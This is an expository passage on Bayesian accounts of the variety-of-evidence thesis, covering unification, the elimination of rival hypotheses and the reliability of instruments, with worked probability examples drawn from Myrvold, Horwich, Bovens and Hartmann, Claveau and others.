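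Myrvold's *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003) uses the logarithm of S to measure how far a hypothesis unifies two findings. On this account, a hypothesis unifies findings by making one informative about the other. This captures much of what Whewell admired in a consilience, as Thomas Young's two calculations of the wavelength of light illustrate.

Suppose the wave theory allows 100 equally likely wavelengths, and the only alternative treats the results from fringes and from thin plates as unrelated numbers, each with the same 100 equally likely values. Suppose also that the wave theory starts with a probability of 0.5. Any particular result from the fringes has a probability of 1/100 on either view, so it supports neither, and the same is true of the thin plates. But a particular pair of matching results has a probability of 1/100 on the wave theory and 1/10,000 on the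 alternative, so a match raises the probability of the wave theory from 0.5 to about 0.99. S, which is about 1.98, accounts for the whole increase.

Here the findings are far from independent given the hypothesis, and it would be a mistake to require that they be. Young needed the two measurements to be independent given the wave theory and a particular wavelength, so that an error in one would not reappear in the other. The wave theory connects the measurements when the wavelength is left open. In the example with H, by contrast, each finding supports H without help from the other, and S falls below 1 only because H itself makes them correlated, so a low S doesn't show that one finding repeats the other.

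Gregory Wheeler called S "focused correlation" in 2009, and Wheeler and Scheines credit Myrvold with introducing it in 1996. They use it to study coherence, the extent to which pieces of evidence go together. Many philosophers have thought that coherent evidence supports a hypothesis that explains the coherence. Wheeler and Scheines prove that if two findings each support a hypothesis and their focused correlation is above 1, the pair also supports it on all five measures they consider. A pair can still support the hypothesis when its focused correlation is below 1, as in a case where it is 0.712 and the posterior is 0.953. They also find that when every finding in the pairs being compared is equally strong by itself, the pair with the higher focused correlation gives more support on all five measures, but the pair with the higher coherence may not.

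What the evidence supports depends on why it coheres. In their example, five friends fall ill on Tuesday. If they all ate at one restaurant on Monday without seeing each other, their illnesses are strong evidence of food poisoning. If they ate in different places but shook hands or kissed during the day, the illnesses are just as coherent, but they point to a virus that passed from one friend to another.

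In the example of the big game, a fan who already knows that the home team's star is healthy might also have a published injury report on that player, a witness's account of the game, or news that the visiting team's star is injured. The injury report adds nothing, however accurate it is, because it bears on the result only through the home star's health. The witness's account always adds something. The visiting star's injury, which is uncorrelated with the home star's health, can add more than the witness's account if that account is strongly enough correlated with the home star's health, because the fan then already had some reason to expect what the witness said.

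These results also count against an older way of defining varied evidence. John Earman, and Colin Howson with Peter Urbach, treated findings as varied to the extent that learning some of them does not make the others much more probable. This definition works if H makes both findings certain, because P(H | E₁, E₂)/P(H) is then 1/P(E₁, E₂), so a less correlated pair gives more support than a more correlated pair whose findings are individually as surprising. But hypotheses seldom entail findings without extra assumptions about instruments and circumstances. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, points out that without entailment, the proof works only if we also hold the correlation given H fixed. He thinks we have no warrant for including that in "other things equal".

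### Does a common origin add anything?

Marc Lange objected in 2004 that Myrvold's measure makes unification both too easy and too hard. The second objection is more serious. We often say that a hypothesis unifies two facts because it traces them to one origin, but it can do this without making either fact informative about the other. For example, if a hypothesis makes both facts certain, learning one cannot make the other more probable.

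Suppose a patient has a fever and a rash. Disease A always causes both, disease B always causes the fever, and disease C always causes the rash. A doctor compares the diagnosis of A with the diagnosis of B and C together. Both diagnoses make the symptoms certain, so the symptoms favour neither, and S is the same for both. Still, most doctors would prefer the single disease, and a defender of explanatory unification would call this reasonable because one cause explains both symptoms.

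In a later reply, *On the Evidential Import of Unification*, Myrvold (2016) accepts that tracing facts to a common origin is a second kind of unification, distinct from making them informative about each other. But for an agent who updates by Bayes's theorem, a common origin adds no support. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only through the probability each gives to that evidence, and the two diagnoses give it the same probability. Anyone who thinks a common origin adds support must point to a relevant difference between humans and an ideal Bayesian agent. Myrvold considers several ways of doing this and concludes that common origins have at best a limited role as a rule of thumb.

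The doctor can still prefer A despite this argument, but for a different reason. If each of the three diseases affects 1 person in 1,000, and B and C strike independently, A is 1,000 times as probable as B and C together, both before and after anyone examines the patient. If B and C were common and A extremely rare, the doctor should prefer the less unified diagnosis. Defenders of explanation can accept this. *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification*, which builds on an example of Lange's, accepts that unifying explanations are not always more plausible.

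The thousandfold advantage becomes evidence if we ask a different question. Suppose researchers know that 1 person in 1,000 gets the fever and 1 in 1,000 gets the rash, but not whether one disease causes both or two unrelated diseases cause one each. The probability that a patient has both symptoms is 1/1,000 if there is one disease and 1/1,000,000 if there are two, so seeing both symptoms in a patient favours a single disease by 1,000 to 1. Neither symptom alone would favour it. This fits Myrvold's demonstration that hypotheses about Reichenbach's common causes belong to the first kind of unification. The symptoms are independent once we know whether the patient has the disease, but they are correlated if we assume only that such a disease exists.

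I think Myrvold is right that a common origin is not a separate source of support. Lange's objection is still useful because we have to specify which hypothesis we are testing to answer it. Someone who argues that several facts must have a single explanation may be relying on how probable that explanation was initially, or on a correlation that the facts would not otherwise have, and only the correlation is evidence from the facts themselves.

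### When the hypothesis is false

The identity also shows how much goes wrong when findings are independent given H but not given its negation. In terms of likelihood ratios, it becomes

LR(E₁, E₂) = LR(E₁) × LR(E₂) × (correlation given H) / (correlation given not-H)

Suppose each finding still has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false, and the two are independent if H is true, but if H is false, some shared circumstance produces either both or neither. Their joint probability given not-H is then 0.2 instead of 0.04, and the likelihood ratio for the pair is 0.81/0.2 = 4.05, which is lower than the 4.5 for one finding alone. The first finding raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.818, and the second lowers it slightly, to 0.802. The second finding counts against H because, once the first has appeared, the second is certain if H is false but only 90% likely if H is true.

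Stegenga and Menon describe two episodes in biology with this kind of hidden dependence. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw a new structure, the mesosome, inside bacteria. It appeared under both electron and light microscopes, and with several ways of fixing the samples. Most scientists now think the procedures created it. The methods shared a technique for preparing the samples, and if mesosomes do not exist, a flaw in that technique would explain why different microscopes kept showing them.

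In the other episode the hypothesis was correct. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that turns harmless pneumonia bacteria into dangerous ones. They analysed the substance's chemical composition, its molecular weight, its absorption of ultraviolet light, its movement in an electric field, its response to enzymes that break down protein and RNA, and its response to one that breaks down DNA. All six tests used material purified in the same way. Critics replied that the samples might contain up to 5% protein, too little for the tests of the day to detect, and that this protein might be causing the change. If so, most of the tests would still have come out much as they did, because nearly all of the sample was DNA. The six results together therefore gave the critics little more reason to change their minds than one or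 two would have.

Philosophers often try to prevent this by requiring that methods rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence and argue that it doesn't guarantee that two findings support a hypothesis more than one does. Their main example is a murder in which half the suspects come from La Jolla, in California. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood, and the laboratory methods for analysing hair and blood share no important assumptions. The suspects divide as follows:

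| | From La Jolla | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 60% | 40% |
| Type A blood | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 20% | 40% |

Blond hair raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, and so does type A blood. If the two traits were independent both among suspects from La Jolla and among those from elsewhere, the pair would raise it to 69%. But among suspects from elsewhere the traits always occur together, while among those from La Jolla they occur together less often than they would by chance. The pair therefore lowers the probability to 33%. In a second example, a nurse reports that a patient is receiving one helpful drug, and a machine shows that the patient is receiving another. Either report alone is good news, but the two drugs combine into a lethal toxin.

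Stegenga and Menon argue that calling the hair and the blood, or the two drugs, dependent in these cases would change the meaning of ontic independence. We can usually tell whether two methods rely on the same physics without knowing which hypothesis they will test, but that doesn't tell us whether their results will interact for a particular hypothesis. Stegenga and Menon admit that their examples are contrived and don't suggest that such cases are common. The examples still show that we need to check the probabilities even when the methods are different.

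Stegenga and Menon's own requirement, conditional probabilistic independence, is that each finding raises the probability of H and that the two are independent both given H and given not-H. Together, two such findings must support H more than either does alone, because the product of two likelihood ratios above 1 is larger than either ratio. At one point Stegenga and Menon write as if independence given H were enough, but the case in which 4.5 fell to 4.05 shows that they are right to require both in their formal definition.

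Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, attacks the whole approach. He lists John Maynard Keynes, Wesley Salmon and Sober among the many writers who have relied on conditional independence, and argues that this condition makes strong support far too easy to get. If we assume a claim is true, he says, the chance that an experiment will support it does not depend on whether a previous run did. Merely repeating the experiment would then satisfy the condition, and scientists could pile up support without devising a different test.

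The objection assumes that we know how often the experiment goes wrong. We usually don't, so we learn something about the apparatus from a first positive result, even if we assume that the claim is true. An experiment with a lasting defect will tend to err in the same direction, so repetitions are not conditionally independent and we cannot multiply as the formula does. Hudson comes close to this diagnosis in suggesting that repeated runs may agree because of shared elements unrelated to the truth of the claim. Repetition does add support, and reasonably so, when every run has a fresh chance of error, as with repeated draws from a bag of known composition.

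A deeper difficulty, which Stegenga and Menon take from Jonah Schupbach, is that "not-H" covers every other hypothesis that might account for the findings, and there is rarely only one. Suppose not-H consists of two equally probable rivals. One gives each finding a probability of 0.4 and the other makes both impossible, so each finding still has an average probability of 0.2 if H is false. If the findings are independent given either rival, their joint probability given not-H is 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08, twice the product of the averages. The likelihood ratio for the pair is then about 10 instead of 20, and the probability of H rises to 0.91 instead of 0.953.

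The first finding rules out one rival and so makes the other more credible. The second finding has a probability of 0.4 under the surviving rival, so its likelihood ratio is only 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, half that of the first. This reduction doesn't involve a faulty instrument or a shared assumption. The second finding would provide more support if the surviving rival made it improbable.

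## Variety as the ruling out of rival explanations

How much a new finding supports a hypothesis depends on which rival explanations it makes less credible. In *Probability and Evidence* (1982), Paul Horwich used this idea to explain why varied evidence is valuable. He considers only rivals with a substantial prior probability. On his account, one body of evidence is more varied than another if many of these rivals make it less probable than the other, and few or none make it more probable.

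If H makes both bodies of evidence certain, Bayes's theorem gives

P(H | varied) / P(H | narrow) = P(narrow) / P(varied)

Each probability on the right is an average over H and its rivals, weighted by their prior probabilities. H contributes the same amount to both averages. The rivals make the varied evidence less probable, so its average is lower and it leaves H with the higher probability.

Strevens illustrates the account with the hypothesis that all ravens are black. Black ravens from France do nothing against the rival hypothesis that European ravens are black and Asian ones are not, because both hypotheses predict them. Black ravens from Asia would refute it. But continents matter only because we find it plausible that colour varies by region. Strevens imagines someone who takes just two rivals seriously. On one, ravens seen on Wednesdays are black and all others white, and on the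 other, the same is true of Sundays. For this person, a worldwide collection of ravens all seen on Sundays would not be varied, while a single French flock watched throughout the week would be. (Strevens has the worldwide collection seen at the weekend, but one black raven on a Saturday would refute both rivals.)

The same evidence can therefore be varied for one person and narrow for another, which makes variety partly subjective. But prior probabilities needn't be guesses. Someone who knows some biology has good reason to think that plumage is more likely to differ between regions than between days of the week.

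### A ceiling set by one rival

One rival that makes the same predictions as H can put a limit on how much any number of findings will support H. Suppose H gives each finding a probability of 0.9. If H is false, either rival A is true, with a probability of 0.3, or rival B is, with a probability of 0.7. A also gives each finding a probability of 0.9, but B gives each only 0.1. The findings are independent given any one of the three hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio for n of them is

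0.9ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.7 × 0.1ⁿ)

Now replace the third finding with one of a different kind, which has a probability of 0.9 on H, 0.1 on A and 0.443 on B. By itself it is exactly as strong as the others, because its average probability if H is false is still 0.34. The results, starting from even odds, are:

| Findings | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.65 | 72.6% |
| Two | 3.24 | 76.4% |
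| Three of the same kind | 3.32 | 76.9% |
| Any number of the same kind | never above 3.33 | never above 77% |
| Two, plus one that A makes improbable | 26.6 | 96.4% |

The ceiling of 3.33 is 1 divided by 0.3, the weight of A. H and A predict the original kind of finding equally well, so the odds between them stay at 10 to 3 however many such findings there are. These findings can only lower the probability of B, and two of them nearly eliminate it. A then accounts for 97% of the remaining probability that H is false. Another finding of the same kind would multiply the odds of H by only 1.03, while the finding that A makes improbable multiplies them by 8.2. That finding counts for three times as much in third place as it would have in first, so it isn't confirmationally independent of the other two, and in this case the dependence is an advantage.

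The strength of the evidence also depends heavily on whether we take A seriously. Someone who gives A no weight would assign each of the original findings a likelihood ratio of 9, and three of them together a ratio of 729. Two people could agree about everything that H, A and B predict and still differ by a factor of more than 200 over how strong the evidence is, only because one of them had never considered A.

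### Rivals and predictability

Earman and Howson and Urbach favoured a definition that doesn't mention rivals. On their definition, varied findings do little to make one another more probable. This leads to the same conclusion as Horwich's account in the example with A and B. If H starts at 50%, a third finding of the original kind has a probability of 62% by itself and 89% given the first two. The finding of a different kind also has a probability of 62% by itself, but only 71% given the first two.

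Strevens thinks the two approaches are formally close but finds the correlation approach less helpful, because it doesn't explain why some findings are more correlated than others. Horwich's account does explain this. The first two findings raise the probability of A from 15% to 23%, and if A is true, we should expect more findings of the same kind.

Wayne (1995), in *Bayesianism and Diverse Evidence*, criticised both approaches. Earman had measured variety by how slowly the probability of each new finding rises as findings accumulate. Wayne objected that this mixes up how strongly the findings are correlated with how surprising each is by itself. On one weekend in November 1974, physicists at two accelerators independently discovered a new particle, the J/psi. The two results were highly correlated, but they were so unexpected that they supported the electroweak model of subatomic interactions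 much more than a wide range of unsurprising measurements did. Wayne therefore redefined variety in terms of correlation alone, and concluded that varied evidence is better only if the individual findings are about equally probable.

Wayne also thought the approach left out the influence of theory. Before Maxwell, physicists reasonably regarded electromagnetic and optical phenomena as very different, but today they regard the two as very similar. An account that takes correlations as given can record this change but can't explain it.

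Myrvold (1996), in *Bayesianism and Diverse Evidence*, a reply to Wayne's paper of the same title, conceded that the correlation approach is incomplete because it leaves out the hypothesis's role in determining which kind of diversity is relevant. In the example of Young's two wavelength measurements, with 100 possible wavelengths, the first result raises the probability that the second will match it from 1% to about 50%. Howson and Urbach's definition therefore counts the two results as extremely similar evidence, although together they strongly support the wave theory. Myrvold's measure S avoids this mistake because it takes into account that the wave theory itself predicts the match.

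### Wayne's case against Horwich

Horwich's derivation assumes that H makes the evidence certain while its rivals give it only some probability. Wayne thought this rarely, if ever, happens in science, and considered cases where H and its rivals are all of one type. If each either entails the evidence or excludes it, Horwich's account becomes circular. It defines varied evidence as evidence that eliminates more rivals, then explains the value of varied evidence by the fact that it eliminates more rivals.

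If all the hypotheses give the evidence only some probability, Wayne showed that varied evidence can do worse. In this counterexample, both rivals make the varied evidence less probable than the narrow evidence:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of varied evidence | Probability of narrow evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| First rival | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Second rival | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

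The narrow evidence raises the probability of H slightly, from 20% to 20.7%, but the varied evidence lowers it to 11.1%.

Fitelson (1997), in *Wayne, Horwich, and Evidential Diversity*, replied that Wayne reads Horwich uncharitably. The varied evidence in the table counts against H, since H makes it even less probable than the rivals do, and Horwich surely didn't mean that evidence against a hypothesis should support it. But requiring both bodies of evidence to support H doesn't solve the problem. If H gave the varied evidence a probability of 0.41 instead of 0.2, that evidence would support H but raise its probability only to 20.4%, still less than the narrow evidence does.

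Fitelson therefore added the condition that both bodies of evidence are equally probable given H. Horwich's conclusion then follows. The two likelihood ratios have the same numerator, and each denominator is a weighted average of the evidence's probabilities under the rival hypotheses. If the varied evidence is less probable under every rival, its average is lower and its likelihood ratio is higher. Fitelson proved that the result also holds when we measure support by the ratio of H's new probability to its old one, or by the difference between them.

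The theorem requires every rival to make the varied evidence less probable, which is a stronger condition than it needs. In the earlier example, B makes the three mixed findings more probable than three of the same kind, at 0.0044 against 0.001. But A makes them far less probable, and the average falls from 0.219 to 0.027. The result depends on this average, so counting the rivals that the evidence disfavours can be misleading.

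Fitelson still thought Horwich's account incomplete. Horwich illustrated it with measurements that lie along a straight line. If the measurements are widely spaced, fewer of the other simple curves will pass through them, so evidence that is varied in the ordinary sense also eliminates more rivals. But suppose H is a complicated curve and its only rival is a straight line. Spreading out the measurements might then move them to the points where the curve crosses the line, and they would no longer be evidence against the line.

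Landes (2020), in *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, constructed cases of this kind. In one, a hypothesis and three rivals assign different probabilities to the values of some quantity. The narrow evidence puts the quantity between 0 and 0.1, and the more spread-out evidence puts it between about 0.86 and 1. Each body of evidence has a probability of about 6.6% under the hypothesis. Under the rivals, the narrow evidence has a probability of about 1% or less, and the spread-out evidence about 6%. If the rivals are equally probable, the narrow evidence supports the hypothesis more strongly, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 10 compared with 1.1 for the spread-out evidence. Landes concludes that elimination can justify the variety-of-evidence thesis only within a narrow domain.

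These cases are a serious problem for the claim that evidence which looks varied is always better. They are less of a problem for judging what a collection of findings is worth, because that depends on the likelihood ratios, whether or not we call the findings varied. Wayne's charge of circularity is fair, but the account is still useful. When someone cites findings from several fields, we should ask whether some serious rival explanation predicts them all.

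### Perrin and Brownian motion

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown was looking through a microscope at pollen granules in water and noticed that they kept moving. Having satisfied himself that currents and evaporation were not responsible, he suspected that the cause lay in the pollen of this particular plant, *Clarkia pulchella*, whose granules were unusually large and cylindrical. He then tried other materials, including powder from a fragment of the Sphinx:

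| What moved | Explanation it counted against |
|---|---|
| Pollen of other plants | The unusual shape of *Clarkia pulchella* granules |
| Other organic matter | A sexual drive in pollen |
| Powdered minerals | A vital force in living matter |

Over the following decades, other experimenters varied the liquid, the container, the lighting and the way they suspended the particles. The motion persisted, although it depended on the size of the particles and the temperature of the liquid. In 1905 Einstein explained it by the movement of the liquid's molecules. The physicist Jean Perrin reviewed the evidence in 1913 and concluded that the motion comes neither from the particles nor from anything outside the liquid, so it must come from movements within the liquid.

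Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, uses this history to argue that independence is the wrong way to define variety. Experiments with pollen and with mineral powder had almost everything in common, including the water and the method of suspension. If one of them was misleading, the other probably was too. The results also would not be independent if Perrin were wrong, since anyone who attributed the motion to something in pollen would expect the next kind of pollen to move after seeing several others do so. Yet Perrin cited these experiments as varied evidence, and Schupbach sees no reason to think that less similar ones would have served him better.

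On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support when it can distinguish H from a rival that the earlier methods did not rule out. The result must be very likely if H is true and very unlikely if the rival is true, so that getting it eliminates the rival. Mineral powder was a good test of the vital-force hypothesis because it contained no living matter. Everything else stayed the same, which made the test better because nothing else could easily explain a difference.

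Testing more kinds of pollen would have been like collecting more findings that rival A predicts. It could have made the vital-force hypothesis look better without helping to decide between it and molecules. The order of the experiments also matters. If Brown had started with mineral powder, which counts against all three explanations in the table, the later pollen experiments would have added very little.

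Schupbach's account builds on Horwich's but drops some of its assumptions. In an earlier paper, *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach points out that Horwich assumed that H entails the evidence and that competing hypotheses are mutually exclusive. Brownian motion doesn't fit the second assumption, because molecules and a vital force could both have moved the particles at once. Schupbach allows two hypotheses to compete if accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain in the evidence so far.

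Eliminating a rival of this kind makes H more probable because the rival was another possible explanation of the evidence. Suppose that, given the experiments with pollen, molecular motion is 80% probable if there is no vital force and 20% probable if there is one. If the probability of a vital force is 40%, the probability of molecular motion is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20%, or 56%. Finding that mineral powder moves just as pollen does nearly rules out a vital force, which raises the probability of molecular motion to about 80%, before we count any further support from the result itself.

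Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that the account fits these experiments but doubts that it extends to most cases in which several mathematical models agree. Molecules can explain why a particle moves under a microscope. But if several epidemiological models predict that a measure will eradicate a disease, the fact that it would do so can't explain why they predict it unless we also assume that the models are reliable on this question.

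Even in Perrin's case, the experiments showed only that the cause of the motion lay in the liquid, not that the liquid consists of molecules. Some other internal agitation could have moved pollen and mineral powder alike. Perrin had further evidence against that possibility. Thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, gave similar values, though they drew on phenomena as different as the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky and radioactivity. If there were no molecules to count, we would have no reason to expect such agreement.

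### Rivals nobody has thought of

Mill's objection to Whewell applies to elimination too, since the true explanation may be one that nobody has considered. *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026) observes that unforeseeable alternatives have repeatedly undone influential arguments of this kind. In 1850 Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Newton's particle theory required the opposite, so the result seemed to leave only the wave theory. Nobody had yet thought of the light quanta that Einstein proposed in 1905, which are neither Newton's particles nor waves in an ether.

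We can always complete a list of hypotheses by adding a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the others is true. Schupbach's calculation for mutually exclusive rivals includes one. Suppose that, after the earlier experiments, H has a probability of 50%, a known rival 30% and the catch-all 20%. A new result is nearly certain if H is true and nearly impossible if the known rival is true. The probability of H then rises to about 83% if the result is 50% likely under the catch-all, but only to about 71% if it is nearly certain under the catch-all.

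The result supports H either way, but nobody can calculate which figure is right. We can work out what a known rival predicts, but the catch-all covers many possible theories, most of which nobody has formulated, so any probability we assign to a new result under it is largely a guess. Varied findings do narrow the possibilities, since an unknown theory would have to account for all of them, but we can't tell how many theories could do so.

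Even a small allowance for unknown rivals limits how strongly evidence can support H. Suppose that if H is false, there is a 1% chance that the truth is some unknown theory that predicts every finding as well as H does. Then the likelihood ratio in favor of H can never exceed 100, however many findings we collect.

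## Shared and separate sources of error

Horwich's examples leave out the possibility that the source of a finding is unreliable, which is a rival explanation for almost any finding. A thermometer may be broken, or a witness may be guessing. A single fault could explain two readings from the same thermometer, but explaining readings from two separate thermometers would take two faults.

Positive results from several independent instruments do not always support a hypothesis more than positive results from a single instrument. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found this in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, where they used the comparison to test the variety-of-evidence thesis, the claim that, other things equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly.

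### Two networks

The comparison needs only two positive reports. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, hold other things equal by giving each report, taken alone, the same likelihood ratio whether it comes from a source already used or from a new one. They compare this to asking whether a varied set of investments yields more than a uniform set, where it would be unfair to give the varied set all the highly rated investments.

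We can draw the two cases as Bayesian networks. In both, arrows run from the hypothesis to the two reports. With two sources, each report also has an arrow from a variable for its own source's reliability. With one source, both reports have arrows from the same reliability variable. Neither network has an arrow between the hypothesis and reliability, because before we see a thermometer's reading, we learn nothing about the temperature from knowing that the thermometer works.

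Bovens and Hartmann use "variety" more narrowly than Horwich did. A recent tick bite and a characteristic rash are better evidence of Lyme disease than vomiting and fever. Horwich's account would class the first pair as more varied because they count more heavily against other diagnoses. Bovens and Hartmann agree that the bite and rash have more diagnostic value but doubt that this has anything to do with diversity.

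### Sources that err at random

In their model, a source is either completely reliable, with probability r, or completely unreliable. A reliable source gives a positive report if the hypothesis is true and a negative one if it is false. An unreliable source is a randomizing source, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth, as if it tossed a new coin each time. In a simplified version that Claveau uses, the sources report directly on the hypothesis H, so a single positive report E has these probabilities:

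- P(E | H) = r + (1 − r)a
- P(E | not-H) = (1 − r)a

If H is false, only an unreliable source can give a positive report. Two reports from separate sources are conditionally independent, so their likelihood ratio is the square of the ratio for one:

LR(two sources) = {[r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a]}²

A single source is either reliable for both reports or unreliable for both. In the unreliable case it has to come up positive twice, which has a probability of a²:

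LR(one source) = [r + (1 − r)a²] / [(1 − r)a²]

The results for two levels of initial trust are:

| r | a | One report | Two reports from one source | Two reports from two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.25 | 7.25 | 5.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 38.5 | 72.25 |

The variety-of-evidence thesis holds in the second row but fails in the first. If H starts at even odds, its probability in the first row rises to 88% when one source reports twice, but only to 84% when two sources report once each.

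To see why, suppose that H is true and that r and a are both 0.2. A single source has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case both its reports will be positive. With two sources, there is a 4% chance that both are reliable and a 6.4% chance that just one is reliable but the other gives a positive report anyway. The chance of two positive reports with at least one reliable source behind them is therefore only 10.4%. Separate sources also make two positive reports with no reliable source behind them less likely, but only slightly, from 3.2% to 2.56%.

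In general, moving from one source to two multiplies the chance of informative agreement by r + 2(1 − r)a and the chance of worthless agreement by 1 − r. Two sources are better when the first number is larger than the second. Rearranging this shows that the thesis fails exactly when

2(1 − r)(1 − a) > 1

The left-hand side is 1.28 in the first row of the table and 0.64 in the second. The thesis can fail only when r and a are both below one half. Claveau calculates that it fails for 15.3% of all possible combinations of r and a, and warns against reading this figure as a probability. This result applies when both reports concern the same thing. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, find that the thesis can fail in more circumstances than this.

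Bovens and Hartmann attribute the failure to changes in how much we trust a source. When a source's second report agrees with its first, we become more confident that it isn't reporting at random, which makes both reports more credible. In the first row, if H starts at even odds, the probability that a single source is reliable rises from 20% to 38% after one positive report and to 76% after two. If we already trusted the source, our trust would have less room to rise. And if a were high, an unreliable source would probably give two positive reports anyway, so they would do little to increase our trust.

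The model is also a counterexample to the idea that evidence is more valuable when its parts are less correlated. In Bovens and Hartmann's original version, sources report on a testable consequence that H makes more probable, instead of on H itself. Suppose this consequence has a probability of 90% if H is true and 10% if it is false, and that r and a are again 0.2. After one positive report, the chance of a second is 51% from the same source and 30% from a new one. Two positive reports from one source are therefore more strongly correlated, yet they raise the probability of H from 50% to 80%, compared with 77% for reports from two sources.

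### Sources that repeat their errors

Claveau accepts the calculation but doubts that unreliable sources in science usually behave like this. Suppose an economist wants to know whether long-lasting unemployment benefits are one cause of France's high unemployment. The economist finds a positive correlation between the length of benefits and the unemployment rate across industrial countries. This could be misleading if, for instance, a third factor affects both. The economist then reruns the same command on the same data. On Bovens and Hartmann's model, getting the same answer should increase our trust in the method, but nobody would be reassured.

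Claveau makes the point more vivid by replacing the data with the prices of two kinds of fish at a Rotterdam market. These prices have no bearing on French unemployment, so the source is certainly unreliable as evidence about it. The model then implies that the two results are independent, so an economist who has just seen a positive correlation should be no more confident than before that the computer will produce a positive one next time.

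Claveau therefore replaces the randomizing source with a systematically biased one, which always gives the same report. A source is now in one of three states:

| State of the source | Prior probability | Report if H is true | Report if H is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | r | Positive | Negative |
| Biased towards positive reports | (1 − r)a | Positive | Positive |
| Biased towards negative reports | (1 − r)(1 − a) | Negative | Negative |

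The number a still gives the probability that an unreliable source will report positively. But it now expresses our uncertainty about which way the source is biased, whereas before it gave the frequency of positive reports. This makes no difference to a single report, whose likelihood ratio is 2.25 in both models when r and a are 0.2. It makes no difference to two separate sources either, and their ratio remains 5.06. The difference appears only when one source reports twice:

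LR(one source) = [r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a] = 2.25

The second report adds no evidence for H. After the first positive report, either the source is reliable and H is true, or the source is biased towards positive reports. The second report is certain to be positive in either case, so its likelihood ratio given the first is 1.

This gives an exact sense to the idea that evidence can count only once. After we hear either report, the other cannot change the odds. The second report is no weaker or less accurate than the first, so someone who heard only the second would learn just as much, and hearing them in the opposite order would lead to the same belief. Jessie was in this position in the case where both friends faithfully repeated one radio forecast.

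In this model, two separate sources are always better than one, as long as there is some chance that they are reliable. A single report has a likelihood ratio above 1, and squaring such a number makes it larger. Longer runs of positive reports show how far apart the two models are, again with r and a at 0.2:

| Number of positive reports | One source, random errors | One source, systematic bias | Separate sources, either model |
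|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 2.25 | 5.06 |
| 10 | about 2.4 million | 2.25 | about 3,300 |

Ten positive reports in a row are compatible with every column, so we can't work out from them which column applies. If there were also a single negative report, we could conclude that the source answers at random, because a source that is reliable or systematically biased in Claveau's sense cannot contradict itself about the same question.

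Usually we don't know whether an unreliable source errs at random or is systematically biased, and even a small suspicion of bias makes a large difference. Suppose that such a source has a 1 in 7 chance of being systematically biased and otherwise errs at random. With r and a at 0.2, two positive reports then have a likelihood ratio of 4.98 if they come from one source and 5.06 if they come from two, so the failure that Bovens and Hartmann found has already disappeared. Further reports from the one source can never raise the ratio above 9.75, because a source biased towards positive reports would give them whether or not H is true. This possibility limits the ratio in the same way as rival A did in the earlier example, and only a different source can raise the limit.

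### Sources that lean one way

Both models assume that reliable sources are always right and that what unreliable sources report is unrelated to the truth. Neither assumption fits a medical trial. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes assume that a typical study detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time. A study sponsored by the drug's manufacturer may be more likely to report that the drug works, but it can still produce an unfavorable result.

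In their model a source is therefore either reliable but fallible, or biased towards positive reports without always giving them. Landes and Osimani (2020), in *On the Assessed Strength of Agents' Bias*, set out the probabilities of a positive report, which we can write as follows:

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable source | t | f |
| Biased source | T, greater than t | F, greater than f |

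None of these four probabilities is 0 or 1. Given the truth about H and whether the source is biased, each of its reports has a separate chance of error.

To compare one source with two, take the case where H is true. Two sources both report positively with probability [rt + (1 − r)T]². For one source the probability is rt² + (1 − r)T², which is larger by r(1 − r)(T − t)². If H is false, it is larger by r(1 − r)(F − f)². Using one source therefore makes agreement more likely whether or not H is true, and it supports H more strongly only if the proportional increase is greater when H is true. After some algebra, r drops out, and the condition for the thesis to fail becomes

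T/F > t/f

Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, states the same condition in different symbols. Under this condition, the variety-of-evidence thesis fails only when a positive report from the biased source is stronger evidence than one from the reliable source. Whether it fails doesn't depend on how likely we think it is that a source is biased.

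The following examples use Osimani and Landes's typical study as the reliable source, so t/f is 16, and give each source a 50% chance of being reliable:

| T and F | One report | Two reports from one source | Two reports from two sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 98% | 1.74 | 1.68 | 3.02 |
| 95% and 50% | 3.18 | 6.11 | 10.1 |
| 99% and 5.5% | 17.0 | 293 | 291 |

The thesis fails only in the last row, where T/F is 18. The advantage of using one source is tiny there, and there seems to be little reason to avoid the biased source, since it detects nearly every real effect and adds very few false alarms.

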